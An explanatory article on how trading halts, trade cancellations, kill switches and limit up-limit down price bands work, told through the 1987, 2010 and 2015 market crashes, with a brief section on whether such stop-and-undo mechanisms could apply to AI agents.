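# Trading halts, trade cancellation and kill switches after flash crashes, and whether AI actions can be stopped and undone in the same way

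## How a trade becomes final, and the ways to stop or reverse it

A flash crash is a fall in market prices that happens, and largely reverses, within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices dropped by more than five percent in a few minutes and then recovered. Regulators and exchanges afterwards rebuilt many of their safeguards against failures at computer speed. These safeguards let them pause trading, cancel trades that have already happened, or cut off a firm whose software has gone wrong. Whether any of this helps depends on how far the trades have got, because a share trade passes through several stages before it is final and becomes harder to undo at each one.

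### From order to match

An investor who wants to sell 100 shares gives the order to a broker, who sends it to an exchange, a marketplace that collects buy and sell orders and matches them by computer. With a market order, she accepts whatever the best available price turns out to be. A limit order sets the lowest price she will take, at the risk that nobody pays it. A stop-loss order turns into a market order once the share price falls to a level she chose in advance. Stop-loss orders can protect investors in a normal market, but in a fast fall, one automatic sale can push the price down to the next investor's stop level and set off another.

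The other side of a trade is often a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes one price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is the ability to trade at once without moving the price much, but they can also pull back. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs' report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), explains that exchange rules required registered market makers to keep quoting on both sides but generally did not dictate the prices. A firm that did not want to trade could offer to buy at one cent, and a market order to sell would execute at that price if there was no better offer. Exchange-traded funds, which usually track an index and whose shares trade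 on an exchange like a company's, also depend on market makers.

The same share can trade in many places. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handled 79.1 percent of the trading in its own listed shares in 2005 and 25.1 percent in 2009. It competed with other exchanges, some 32 dark pools (private venues that do not display their quotes) and more than 200 brokers that filled orders in-house. A consolidated price feed publishes the exchanges' best quotes and latest trades as one stream. With some exceptions, US rules forbid trades at a worse price than the best automated quote displayed elsewhere, so orders go to the venue with that quote. If only one exchange halts a share, orders can go to another.

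Until an order is matched, the sender can withdraw it without loss to anyone, and high-frequency trading firms do this throughout the day. The exchange can also refuse an order before it is matched. Under Nasdaq's 2010 rules, the exchange cancelled any part of most market orders that would have traded too far from the best national quote. The limit was 25 cents or 5 percent, whichever was greater. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) rejected orders in its main share-index future if the price was more than 12 index points from the last trade, or if the order exceeded 2,000 contracts, worth about $110 million at the time.

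Only software can make such checks in time. Nasdaq reported taking an average of 294 microseconds to accept an order, process it, and acknowledge or fill it, so in practice a mistaken market order has already been filled by the time a person notices it. The firms best placed to check their own orders also have a reason to check less, because every filter in a trading program slows it down, as CFTC and SEC staff pointed out.

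### From match to settlement

Matching a buy order with a sell order creates a contract that neither side can cancel on its own. The exchange reports the price to the consolidated feed and the trade details to a clearing house.

An exchange can void a trade after it has been reported to the feed, but by then other traders and their programs have seen the price and may have acted on it. CFTC and SEC staff gave the example of a share that last traded at $20. A malfunction at one firm produces a series of trades above $50 on several exchanges, and other firms' automated systems follow, so one firm's error leads to trades among many firms.

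Clearing establishes who owes what to whom. For US shares, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) does this as a central counterparty. It becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so no broker depends on the broker it originally traded with. NSCC also nets trades, which means it reduces all of a member's trades in one share on one day to a single position, and all the member's cash debits and credits to a single sum (SEC, 2022). A broker whose customers bought 5,000 shares of a company and sold 4,200 ends the day with a right to receive 800.

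Settlement, the exchange of the shares for the money, completes the trade. NSCC's sister company, the Depository Trust Company, holds securities in bulk and keeps the record of who owns them. Ownership passes when the depository moves shares from one member's account to another, which it does by what the SEC (2017) called a "bookkeeping entry" and rarely with paper certificates.

Before settlement, an executed trade is a recorded obligation, so an exchange can undo it easily. Suppose the exchange voids a purchase of 1,000 of the 5,000 shares above. Instead of receiving 800 shares, the broker now has to deliver 200. The seller's position changes by 1,000 in the other direction, and nobody has to hand anything back. On 6 May 2010, the many cancelled trades delayed NSCC's end-of-day processing, but every member still paid what it owed on time the next morning.

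This is possible for two reasons. First, although US shares trade in many places, virtually all broker-to-broker trades pass through NSCC and the depository, according to DTCC, the parent of both companies. A correction made there therefore reaches both sides. Second, the brokers have joined exchanges whose rules allow cancellation. Under those rules, parties should honour their trades unless a trade is clearly erroneous, meaning its price is so far from the recent price that it is unrealistic to think the two sides had come to a "meeting of the minds".

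Once the shares and the money have moved, an entry in the clearing record is no longer enough to undo the trade. The buyer may have sold the shares on, and the seller may have spent the money. Someone can still order a refund or a purchase of replacement shares, but this is compensation, a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. Restoration, a return to the state before the action, is much easier before the trade settles. Recoverability includes both, and is the degree to which people can stop harm and then reverse it or compensate for it.

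Even a trade that hasn't settled can be difficult to reverse. Suppose a trader buys shares at $10 during a crash and sells them at $18 twenty minutes later. If the exchange cancels her purchase but not her sale, she owes shares she doesn't have and must buy them at the current price. The longer an exchange waits to cancel trades, the more people it puts in this position, so exchanges set cancellation deadlines that don't depend on the settlement date. In 2010, CME generally would not consider a cancellation request received more than eight minutes after the trade. ICE Futures U.S. gave traders five minutes to complain and generally decided within fifteen minutes of the trade.

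### How long a trade stays unsettled

US markets settled trades in one day in the 1920s. The period grew to five days as the number of investors, trading volumes and paperwork increased, and regulators have been shortening it since the late 1980s. The SEC adopted a three-day standard in 1993. That standard still applied in 2010, so a share sold on Thursday 6 May 2010 was due to settle on Tuesday 11 May. The standard fell to two days in September 2017. Trades made on or after 28 May 2024 settle on the next business day, according to the SEC's investor bulletin *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, so the same Thursday sale would now settle on Friday.

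The argument for faster settlement is that someone may default on a trade before it settles. In 1992 an industry task force summed this up as "time equals risk", and added that a shorter cycle reveals problems before they spread. But each day removed from the cycle also leaves one day less to cancel a trade by adjusting the record. So far the lost time looks unimportant, since exchanges that decide on cancellations within minutes or hours still finish well inside one business day. It would matter more if trades settled on the day they were made, which the SEC said in 2022 it was actively assessing. DTCC already offers same-day settlement for trades that reach it by 11:30 in the morning, and the depository settles those almost immediately after clearing.

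### The crash of 1987 and the first planned halts

The idea of stopping a whole market by rule is older than high-speed trading. On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 508 points, or almost 23 percent. The NYSE had no circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops activity when a measured quantity, such as a price move, passes a set threshold. Trading broke down anyway, and by the middle of the next day many individual shares had stopped trading. The Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) reports that the Chicago options and futures exchanges suspended their share-index contracts because more than 20 percent of the underlying shares were not trading, although the NYSE was officially open. The Federal Reserve's payment system had delays, and banks hesitated to lend because they could not tell whether the clearing houses were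 solvent.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), under Nicholas Brady, concluded that planned and coordinated halts were far better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A working group of the main financial regulators then proposed thresholds, which the exchanges adopted in October 1988. Trading would halt for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then drops of about 12 and 20 percent. The regulators meant these halts to be rare. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, said, "Hopefully, we won't see a circuit breaker trigger" (Los Angeles Times, *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*). Opponents in the industry thought that a halt would frighten investors into selling more and would come too late anyway (Los Angeles Times, *SEC Will Allow Trading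 Halts if Prices Plunge*).

The first halt came nine years later, on 27 October 1997. By then the exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the index had risen so far that a 350-point fall was only 4.54 percent. SEC staff found that the market had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Prices then dropped rapidly to the 550-point mark, and the market closed half an hour early. This fits the opponents' prediction but does not prove it, because nobody knows what prices would have done without the halt. Regulators did accept that the thresholds were badly set. From April 1998 trading halted at falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, and a 10 percent fall at or after 2:30 p.m. no longer stopped trading. These rules were in force on 6 May 2010 and did not trigger a halt.

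### Halt, cancellation and kill switch

A halt stops further harm and gives buyers time to appear and people time to find out what is going on. It does not cancel earlier trades, though, and a faulty program that nobody has repaired can resume when the market does. The exchange only has to know that a price has moved too far, not why. The drawback of such a simple measure is that it shuts out everyone, including investors who had nothing to do with the failure and may badly need to trade.

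An exchange cancels a trade by declaring it void after it has been executed, so that neither side owes anything under it. To do this fairly, the exchange needs a record of both parties and some idea of what the price should have been. Cancellation does not prevent the next bad trade, and it takes a gain away from a counterparty who may have done nothing wrong.

A kill switch cancels all the open orders of one firm or system and blocks new ones, while the rest of the market keeps trading. Someone must first work out which firm is at fault, which can be hard when thousands of orders arrive every second. The switch also doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm that uses it after 20 minutes still has 20 minutes of unwanted trades to deal with. A serious failure may call for a trading halt and trade cancellations as well as a kill switch, and an exchange or firm that has only one of these may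 lack the one it needs.

### Five questions for every failure

Failures of this kind differ in their technology and their size, but the same questions can be put to each:

1. What signal showed the failure?
2. Who could act, and how fast?
3. What could be reversed, and until when?
4. Who bore the loss?
5. What rule changed afterwards?

The question about speed has two parts because whoever can react fastest often lacks the authority to cancel a trade. A program may react in milliseconds but have no power to void anything, while the official who has that power may need an hour and a conference call. The question about loss matters because reversing a trade usually moves a loss from one party to another. If an exchange cancels a sale at one cent, the seller gets her shares back and the buyer loses a windfall, or loses real money if he has already resold them.

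People now ask these questions about AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions such as editing files or sending messages. They ask because agents can act faster than their operators can follow and because some proposals for controlling them borrow the circuit breaker and the kill switch from finance. In markets, those devices rely on a price everyone can see and a delay before a trade becomes final. An agent that deletes a file or sends a message may operate where neither exists.

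## 6 May 2010: a five-second halt and 20,000 cancelled trades

Share prices were already falling on the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010 amid fears that Greece would default on its debts. The Dow had lost about 1.5 percent by 2:00 p.m. in New York and 3.9 percent by 2:42. It then dropped another 573 points in five minutes, and at 2:47 it was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close. It regained 543 points in the next minute and a half and ended the day down 3.2 percent. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) gave Congress these figures five days later in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*.

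The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, and even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered it that late in the day. CME paused its main share-index future for five seconds during the crash, and the share exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards.

### The sale of 75,000 futures contracts

The steepest part of the fall began in Chicago, in CME's E-mini S&P 500 future, which tracks an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the final report by CFTC and SEC staff. The staff did not name the seller, but Daly identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed in *The Telltale Trade*, a column in the trade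 press.

The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took. CME's limit of 2,000 contracts applied to each order separately, so it did not restrict the program, which sent many small orders. The program sold the first 75,000 contracts in about twenty minutes. The company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours to sell.

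Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. High-frequency trading firms buy some of these and sell them to each other. Volume rises to 60,000 and the program sells 5,400, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. Something like this happened on 6 May. CFTC and SEC staff found that in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 p.m., high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

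Meanwhile, the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. and about $58 million, or roughly a thousand contracts, by 2:45. With so few buyers left, the price fell 1.7 percent in 15 seconds to its low for the day, 1,056 points.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m., a CME safeguard called stop logic, which guards against the chain reaction that stop-loss orders can cause, paused trading in the E-mini. Suppose the last trade was at 1,060, few buyers remain, and many investors have left stop-loss orders at 1,059 and below. Before executing these orders one after another, CME's system checks how far they would move the price, and it pauses trading if the move would be more than six points.

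Six points was a little over half a percent of the E-mini's price, a far tighter limit than the market-wide circuit breaker's 10 percent. Stop logic could be this sensitive because it responded to a fall that waiting orders were about to cause, and because the pause was so short that a false alarm did traders little harm. Six points was also CME's "no bust" range, within which it would let trades stand. Pausing before the price left that range reduced the number of trades CME might later have to cancel.

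The system applied a rule that CME had written in advance, so no official had to decide anything during those five seconds. The same rule had already halted E-mini trading several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the E-mini stopped falling and soon rose, reaching 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53. CFTC and SEC staff concluded that selling pressure had eased during the pause and that buyers had returned. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the rebound began before the big seller stopped. This makes it likely that the pause helped, though one episode cannot prove it. The price had already fallen a long way, and bargain hunters might have bought at 1,056 without any pause.

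The pause also did not directly help shares. Exchanges later cancelled 11,446 share trades made between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and another 4,703 made between 2:50 and 2:55, when the future's price was well into its recovery.

### Trades at a penny

The fall spread from futures to shares through traders who compare their prices. When the E-mini becomes cheap relative to the shares of the 500 companies in the index, these traders buy the future and sell the shares, which pushes share prices down. Most shares fell about as far as the index did. In their preliminary report, CFTC and SEC staff calculated that about 86 percent of US-listed securities fell less than 10 percent from their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14 percent fell further, and about 200 securities traded at almost nothing.

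These extreme prices came from a second loss of liquidity, in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop automatically after a sudden price move so that staff could look at what was happening. This was sensible for each firm, but together they removed much of the buying from the market. Some brokers that normally filled small investors' orders in-house also began sending them to the exchanges, which added to the selling.

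Market makers had a duty to keep quoting prices, and many whose systems had stopped met it with stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent at which nobody expected to trade. Once market orders had used up every serious offer, the exchanges' computers executed the next orders against these stub quotes. One stock opened above $40, traded at one cent, and closed above $40. Schapiro thought a human would probably have refused to complete such trades.

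Stub quotes existed on the selling side too. Some buyers paid $100,000 for a share, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the final report. Very low prices were much more common. Exchanges cancelled 17,201 trades below the 2:40 price, including 7,416 at five cents or less, and 3,560 trades above it.

Many of the sellers in these trades were selling short, meaning they sold shares they did not own and would have to buy or borrow to deliver. Short sales made up about 70 percent of the cancelled trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent over the next five minutes. So the penny trades were not all panic sales by small investors or stop-loss orders that had gone wrong.

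Exchange-traded funds were affected most. They made up about a tenth of all securities but 227 of the 326 in which exchanges cancelled trades. In slides for a joint meeting of the two agencies, the SEC (2010) reported that exchanges had cancelled trades in 27 percent of all such funds, and that most of those trades were at stub quotes. The funds' managers told the SEC that they had no significant internal problems that day and calculated the value of their holdings at 4 p.m. as usual. One explanation is that market makers price a fund from the shares it holds and protect themselves by trading those shares or a future, so when they no longer trusted those prices, they could not price the funds or protect themselves.

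Trading volume gives a misleading picture of whether the largest suppliers of liquidity pulled out. The ten largest on each exchange, taken together, supplied more shares than they took throughout the hour from 2:00 to 3:00 p.m., and supplied more when volume jumped at 2:40. But CFTC and SEC staff warned that these figures left out the prices of the trades and could hide large differences between firms. For example, a firm that buys 1,000 shares at a penny from someone with no other buyer counts as supplying liquidity.

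### The New York Stock Exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing a falling share. If the price moved far enough, the exchange switched from automatic trading to a manual auction for a while, which gave the market maker responsible for the share time to look for buyers. The exchange called the price levels that triggered this slow mode liquidity replenishment points. Between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, more than 200 securities went into slow mode for longer than a second. In the next half hour, about 1,000 did.

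Some people in the industry thought the slow mode had made the crash worse. The exchange kept displaying a quote for a slowed share, but nobody could trade on it immediately and other venues were free to ignore it. Orders therefore went to venues that still traded automatically, where there might be fewer buyers, and pushed the price down further. Others thought the slow mode had worked as intended, because the delay attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

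Nearly 83 percent of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its slow mode cannot explain most of the penny trades. The slow mode may have hurt some of the 56 securities, out of 326, that had their main listing there. The second group could also point out that the exchange did not have to cancel any trades that day, while Nasdaq had to cancel 12,306. This is weaker evidence, because the exchange's record would be just as clean if the slow mode had sent the worst trades elsewhere.

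A similar dispute concerned NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange under the same ownership and the main listing venue for almost all exchange-traded funds. US rules let an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly fails to answer within one second. Nasdaq stopped sending orders to Arca at 2:37 p.m., and a sister exchange did the same a minute later. Arca denied having had a systems problem that justified this. The timing looks suspicious given how badly the funds fared, and CFTC and SEC staff thought the loss of access to Arca might have affected trading in the funds more than in other securities. They had not yet worked out the size of the effect in their preliminary report, and they noted that brokers and the other exchanges could still send orders directly to Arca.

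CME's pause stopped all trading in the E-mini because the future traded only at CME. A New York-listed share, however, could trade in dozens of other places, and no single exchange had the power to pause it everywhere.

### The dispute over causes

The large sale of futures was central to the account by CFTC and SEC staff, as were the already nervous market and high-frequency firms' reaction to the sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read their report as showing that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

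CME objected to the focus on its customer, saying that the orders were legitimate, that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising. The staffs' own figures agree with the last point, since the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. But the day's total volume is the wrong comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold a net total of just over 80,000 contracts, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. One seller therefore accounted for more than 40 percent of the net selling when there were too few buyers.

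Many people suspected the high-frequency firms of causing the crash. The economist Albert Kyle, who studied CME's trading records with Andrei Kirilenko and other co-authors, argued that these firms held too few contracts to cause or prevent it. Their combined net holding peaked at about 3,300 contracts, less than a twentieth of the fund's sale, which supports his argument. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle says the firms softened the fall by buying during the first minutes, then made it worse by selling what they had bought. They also made the fund's program sell faster by trading so much with each other.

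Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. They said his large sell orders had made the market look full of sellers and had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea established that he broke the law, but not how much he moved the price on 6 May. He had used the same method on many other days without a crash, and he switched his program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the worst few minutes.

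The most plausible explanation is that a large sale hit a market short of buyers and sped up as trading grew more frantic. Sarao's orders may have made the shortage worse. This explanation took nearly five months to assemble and is still disputed. Stop logic worked without anyone needing to know the cause. A kill switch would have been much harder to use, because someone would have had to decide within minutes which firm to cut off, and the obvious candidate was an investor making a lawful trade.

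### The decision to cancel at 60 percent

The share exchanges had rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, but these left much to officials' judgment. For an isolated mistake in one or a few securities, exchanges typically cancelled trades that were at least 10 to 20 percent away from the recent price. After the market closed on 6 May, officials from all the share exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60 percent away from the last trade at or before 2:40. The next day, the options exchanges made a similar decision about some of their own trades.

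For a share that traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., the 60 percent limits were $16 and $64. A sale of 100 shares at $16.10 stood, and the seller received $1,610 for shares that had been worth $4,000 a few minutes earlier. A sale of 100 shares at $15.90 was cancelled, so the seller got the shares back and could sell them for close to $4,000 once the price recovered, ending up more than $2,000 better off than the first seller.

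CFTC and SEC staff counted the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at less than the 2:40 price. The table applies their price ranges to the $40 share.

| Sale price of a share worth $40 at 2:40 p.m. | Number of trades, all securities | Result under the 60 percent standard |
|---|---|---|
| $36 to $40 | 4,912,125 | Stood |
| $32 to $36 | 63,890 | Stood |
| $24 to $32 | 19,035 | Stood |
| $16 to $24 | 4,201 | Stood |
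| Below $16 | 14,473 | Cancelled |

The count leaves out trades with unreliable time stamps, so its last row is somewhat smaller than the number of low-priced trades that the exchanges cancelled in those 20 minutes. About 98 percent of the counted trades took place within 10 percent of the earlier price. More than 87,000 trades at discounts of 10 to 60 percent were not cancelled. Procter & Gamble traded as low as $39.37, 36 percent below its 2:40 price, and that sale stood. The exchanges cancelled no trades in any of the 30 companies in the Dow.

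A limit of 20 percent would have cancelled about 23,000 more of these sales. This would have helped more sellers but undone purchases by people who bought when hardly anyone else would. Some of those buyers had already resold or hedged the shares, and cancellation would have left them with a loss. A high limit confined the cancellations to indefensible prices. But the exchanges chose the limit after the crash, when every trader could already work out how much he would gain or lose from it.

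The first official count of the cancellations was too low. On 11 May Schapiro told Congress that exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities. A week later CFTC and SEC staff put the figure at 326 securities and 20,761 trades, which the final report rounded to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Schapiro's early figure covered only the 20 minutes to which the common 60 percent standard applied. The later total includes every share trade that exchanges cancelled that day, including 209 made before 2:40 and 2,301 made after 3:00. About 1,150 of the trades after 3:00 were less than 60 percent above the 2:40 price, so that standard does not explain all the cancellations.

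The cancelled trades were small in dollar value. The shares in them were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices, while investors traded more than $56 billion of shares in the 20 minutes after 2:40.

### Fear of cancellation

The possibility of cancellation also affected the crash while it was happening. Trading firms told CFTC and SEC staff that they had stopped trading partly because an exchange might cancel one side of their trades and leave the other side standing. They also doubted whether the prices they saw were real, were close to their own loss limits, and worried that their systems could not cope with the volume. Some feared a disaster that they had not yet heard about.

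Suppose an exchange-traded fund that is normally worth $50 falls to $19. A trading firm thinks this price is absurd and buys 10,000 shares for $190,000. It sells E-mini futures at the same time to hedge against a fall in the market. The limit for this fund turns out to be $20, and the exchange cancels the purchase that evening. The firm is left with only the futures position, which has lost money because the market rose. If it had paid $21 a share, it would have kept the shares and made a large profit. When it bought at 2:50 p.m., the firm could not know which would happen, because nobody had chosen the limit yet.

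Cancelling trades also reduces the reward for buying in a crash. If the price recovers, the exchange may cancel the trade as an error, but if the price stays low because the bad news is real, the exchange has no reason to cancel and the buyer keeps the loss. A firm that expects this will offer to buy less, or only at a price unlikely to count as an error, just when sellers most need buyers.

The evidence that fear of cancellation kept buyers out of the market on 6 May comes from interviews, and nobody has measured how much buying was lost. Firms explaining why they had left the market also had a motive to blame the exchanges' rules. Still, the fear was reasonable. Many firms complained to CFTC and SEC staff that outsiders could not follow how the exchanges had chosen the 60 percent limit, and the staff accepted that uncertainty about cancellation can make firms less willing to trade.

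The exchanges could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the limits in advance, while keeping the power to cancel. On 10 May Schapiro met the heads of six markets and of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. They agreed that rules on halts and erroneous trades had to be clear to everyone and apply across the whole market. Fixed cancellation thresholds followed, along with single-share pauses that applied on every exchange at once. Regulators later replaced the pauses with price bands. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended stub quotes. In shares covered by the new pauses, market makers generally had to quote within 8 percent of the best national price, so a market maker in a $40 share could no longer meet its obligation by bidding a penny.

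## Limit up-limit down: price bands for single stocks, from August 2015 to overnight trading

Exchanges began pausing trading in single shares on 10 June 2010, five weeks after the flash crash. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell 10 percent within five minutes, its listing exchange paused trading for at least five minutes, and all other venues had to stop too. Trading then restarted with an auction. The rule covered about a thousand larger companies and some exchange-traded funds from September 2010, and the remaining US-listed shares from June 2011.

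The price of a completed trade triggered the pause, so at least one bad trade had to happen first. A single mistake could also stop a healthy market. Suppose a share trades steadily at $40 and a trader sells 100 shares at $34 by mistake. That 15 percent fall halts trading in the stock for five minutes, although nobody thinks the company is worth less, and the exchange may still have to cancel the trade. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, by the SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017), reports that erroneous trades set off halts throughout the life of the rule.

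Some exchanges also had their own safeguards. In March 2011 Nasdaq got permission to pause trading in 100 of its stocks for 60 seconds after a sharp move, but it never used this power because an industry-wide plan was on the way. The New York Stock Exchange kept its slow mode until January 2015, although by 2013 it and its sister exchange handled only 12 to 13 percent of US share trading.

The exchanges filed the industry-wide plan, called limit up-limit down (LULD), in April 2011, and the SEC approved it as a trial in May 2012. The plan sets a price band for each stock, which may not trade above or below the band's current limits. The bands covered the largest companies from April 2013 and all listed stocks by May 2014. The SEC made the plan permanent in April 2019.

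### How the bands work

The bands start from a reference price, which is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. Two data processors, which also run the consolidated price feed, calculate this average continuously. They update the reference price only when it is at least 30 seconds old and the new average differs from it by 1 percent or more. The first reference price of the day is the opening price on the listing exchange. If the share does not trade at the opening, the processors use the previous day's closing price.

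The band's width depends on the share's previous closing price and tier. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about a thousand large companies, and funds whose average trading exceeds $2 million a day. Tier 2 contains almost everything else, including all leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily gain or loss of an index. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current percentages.

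| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for all of Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares below $3. The formula is the same for every share:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

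For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25, 5 percent is $1.25. The lower band is therefore $23.75 and the upper band $26.25.

Suppose a rumour about the company makes buyers withdraw, leaving $23.50 as the highest bid. This is below the lower band of $23.75, so the price feed marks the bid as one that nobody can trade against. A seller who would have taken $23.50 has to wait or ask for more. She offers 1,000 shares at $23.75, the lowest price the band allows. The best offer now equals the lower band, so the share immediately enters a limit state.

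For the next 15 seconds, the share can trade only at $23.75 and the reference price does not change. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw their offers, normal trading resumes. If sellers are still waiting at $23.75 when the 15 seconds end, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause at every venue. The same rules apply in reverse when buyers push a share up to $26.25 and nobody will sell.

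After the pause, the listing exchange collects buy and sell orders and holds a single-price auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price. If it is $22, the new bands are $20.90 and $23.10. The share can keep falling if the rumour is true, but it falls in steps, with five minutes between them for buyers to appear. In the last ten minutes of the day, under the LULD Plan, the listing exchange skips the reopening and goes straight to its closing auction.

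Like CME's five-second stop logic, the limit state gives buyers a moment to return before a longer halt. A mistaken order to sell at $20 also does much less damage than it could in 2010. It cannot trade below $23.75, so it does not halt the share by itself.

Bands limit how fast a price moves, but do little to limit how far it moves over a longer period. If the same $25 share falls steadily to $20 over an hour, it loses about 8 cents a minute. The five-minute average is then usually only 1 or 2 percent above the current price, so the share loses a fifth of its value without touching a band. The exchanges intended this because they did not want to stop prices from responding to news. Bands may also have drawbacks. Some models predict a magnet effect, in which prices move faster towards a limit as they near it. And because all venues get the bands from the same two processors, a processor fault,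 like the one in June 2024, can affect many venues at once.

### Early results

Moise and Flaherty compared the first phases of the plan with the single-share pauses it replaced. The number of pauses per day fell significantly in Tier 1 but rose in Tier 2. During a period of less than four months when the bands covered both tiers, Tier 1 shares had pauses on 18 percent of days, while Tier 2 shares had limit states and pauses every day.

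Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, so the short wait avoided many halts. After a pause, prices tended to return to their earlier range. This suggests that many pauses happened because buyers or sellers had briefly disappeared, rather than because news had changed what a company was worth.

Moise and Flaherty found no overall drop in cancelled trades compared with the period of single-share pauses, although price bands should reduce the need for cancellation. Their data did not include the reason for each cancellation, and only some of the cancelled trades were clearly erroneous. The plan also still allowed some erroneous trades at prices inside the bands. Exchanges did not narrow their cancellation rules until 2022.

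### The morning of 24 August 2015

The bands faced their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling around the world. The Dow fell more than 1,000 points soon after the opening and closed down 588 (CNN, 2015). Share-index futures had dropped 5 percent, the most their own limit allowed, before the US share market opened, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m.

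The SEC staff study *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), whose main findings were reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, shows how few buy orders there were to match the sell orders that day. In the minutes after the opening, trading volume in the largest companies was more than five times its usual level. The number of shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was down by more than 70 percent for those companies and by more than 90 percent for exchange-traded funds. Within 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 had traded at least 10 percent below Friday's close.

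The bands and the selling together produced 1,278 trading halts, compared with a few dozen on a normal day. InvestmentNews reported in *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, nearly all of them funds, and 220 were in other securities. Affected funds averaged just over three halts each, while about 80 percent of funds had none. Other published counts differ. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, gave more than 1,250 halts in 455 securities, and The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributed all 1,278 to the 327 funds, which the SEC staff's breakdown contradicts.

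More of the halts came while prices were recovering than while they were falling, so a safeguard against sudden falls held back the recovery for much of the morning. BlackRock (2015), a large fund manager, counted 773 halts at the upper band and 505 at the lower one. Nadig (2015), drawing on the SEC study in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, reported that 60 percent of halts came as prices were rising from their lows.

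### Why funds traded far from the value of their holdings

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders profit from any gap. If a fund whose holdings are worth $50 a share falls to $48, a trader can buy the fund and sell the holdings. This pushes the prices back together, but only if she can trade both and knows what the holdings are worth.

On 24 August she often could not. The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares through a partly manual process, which took longer on a volatile day. It had opened only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies it listed by 9:35 a.m., and 86 percent by 9:45. The shares could trade elsewhere in the meantime, but their prices were less reliable without their main market. A halt in the fund itself was another obstacle, because a trader who had bought or sold the holdings could not be sure when she could make the offsetting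 trade in the fund.

Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. All Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time, yet a popular fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, according to InvestmentNews. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds paused because trading volume jumped while liquidity fell. Funds were more likely to pause if they moved closely with the S&P 500 or if their shares traded less often. This fits a rush to sell the US market as a whole, including through funds that normally found buyers easily.

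The gap between the best buying and selling prices also widened. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that, on average, the gap in funds was seven times as wide that day as over the next five trading days. As in 2010, market makers had reason to pull back from funds whose holdings they could not price.

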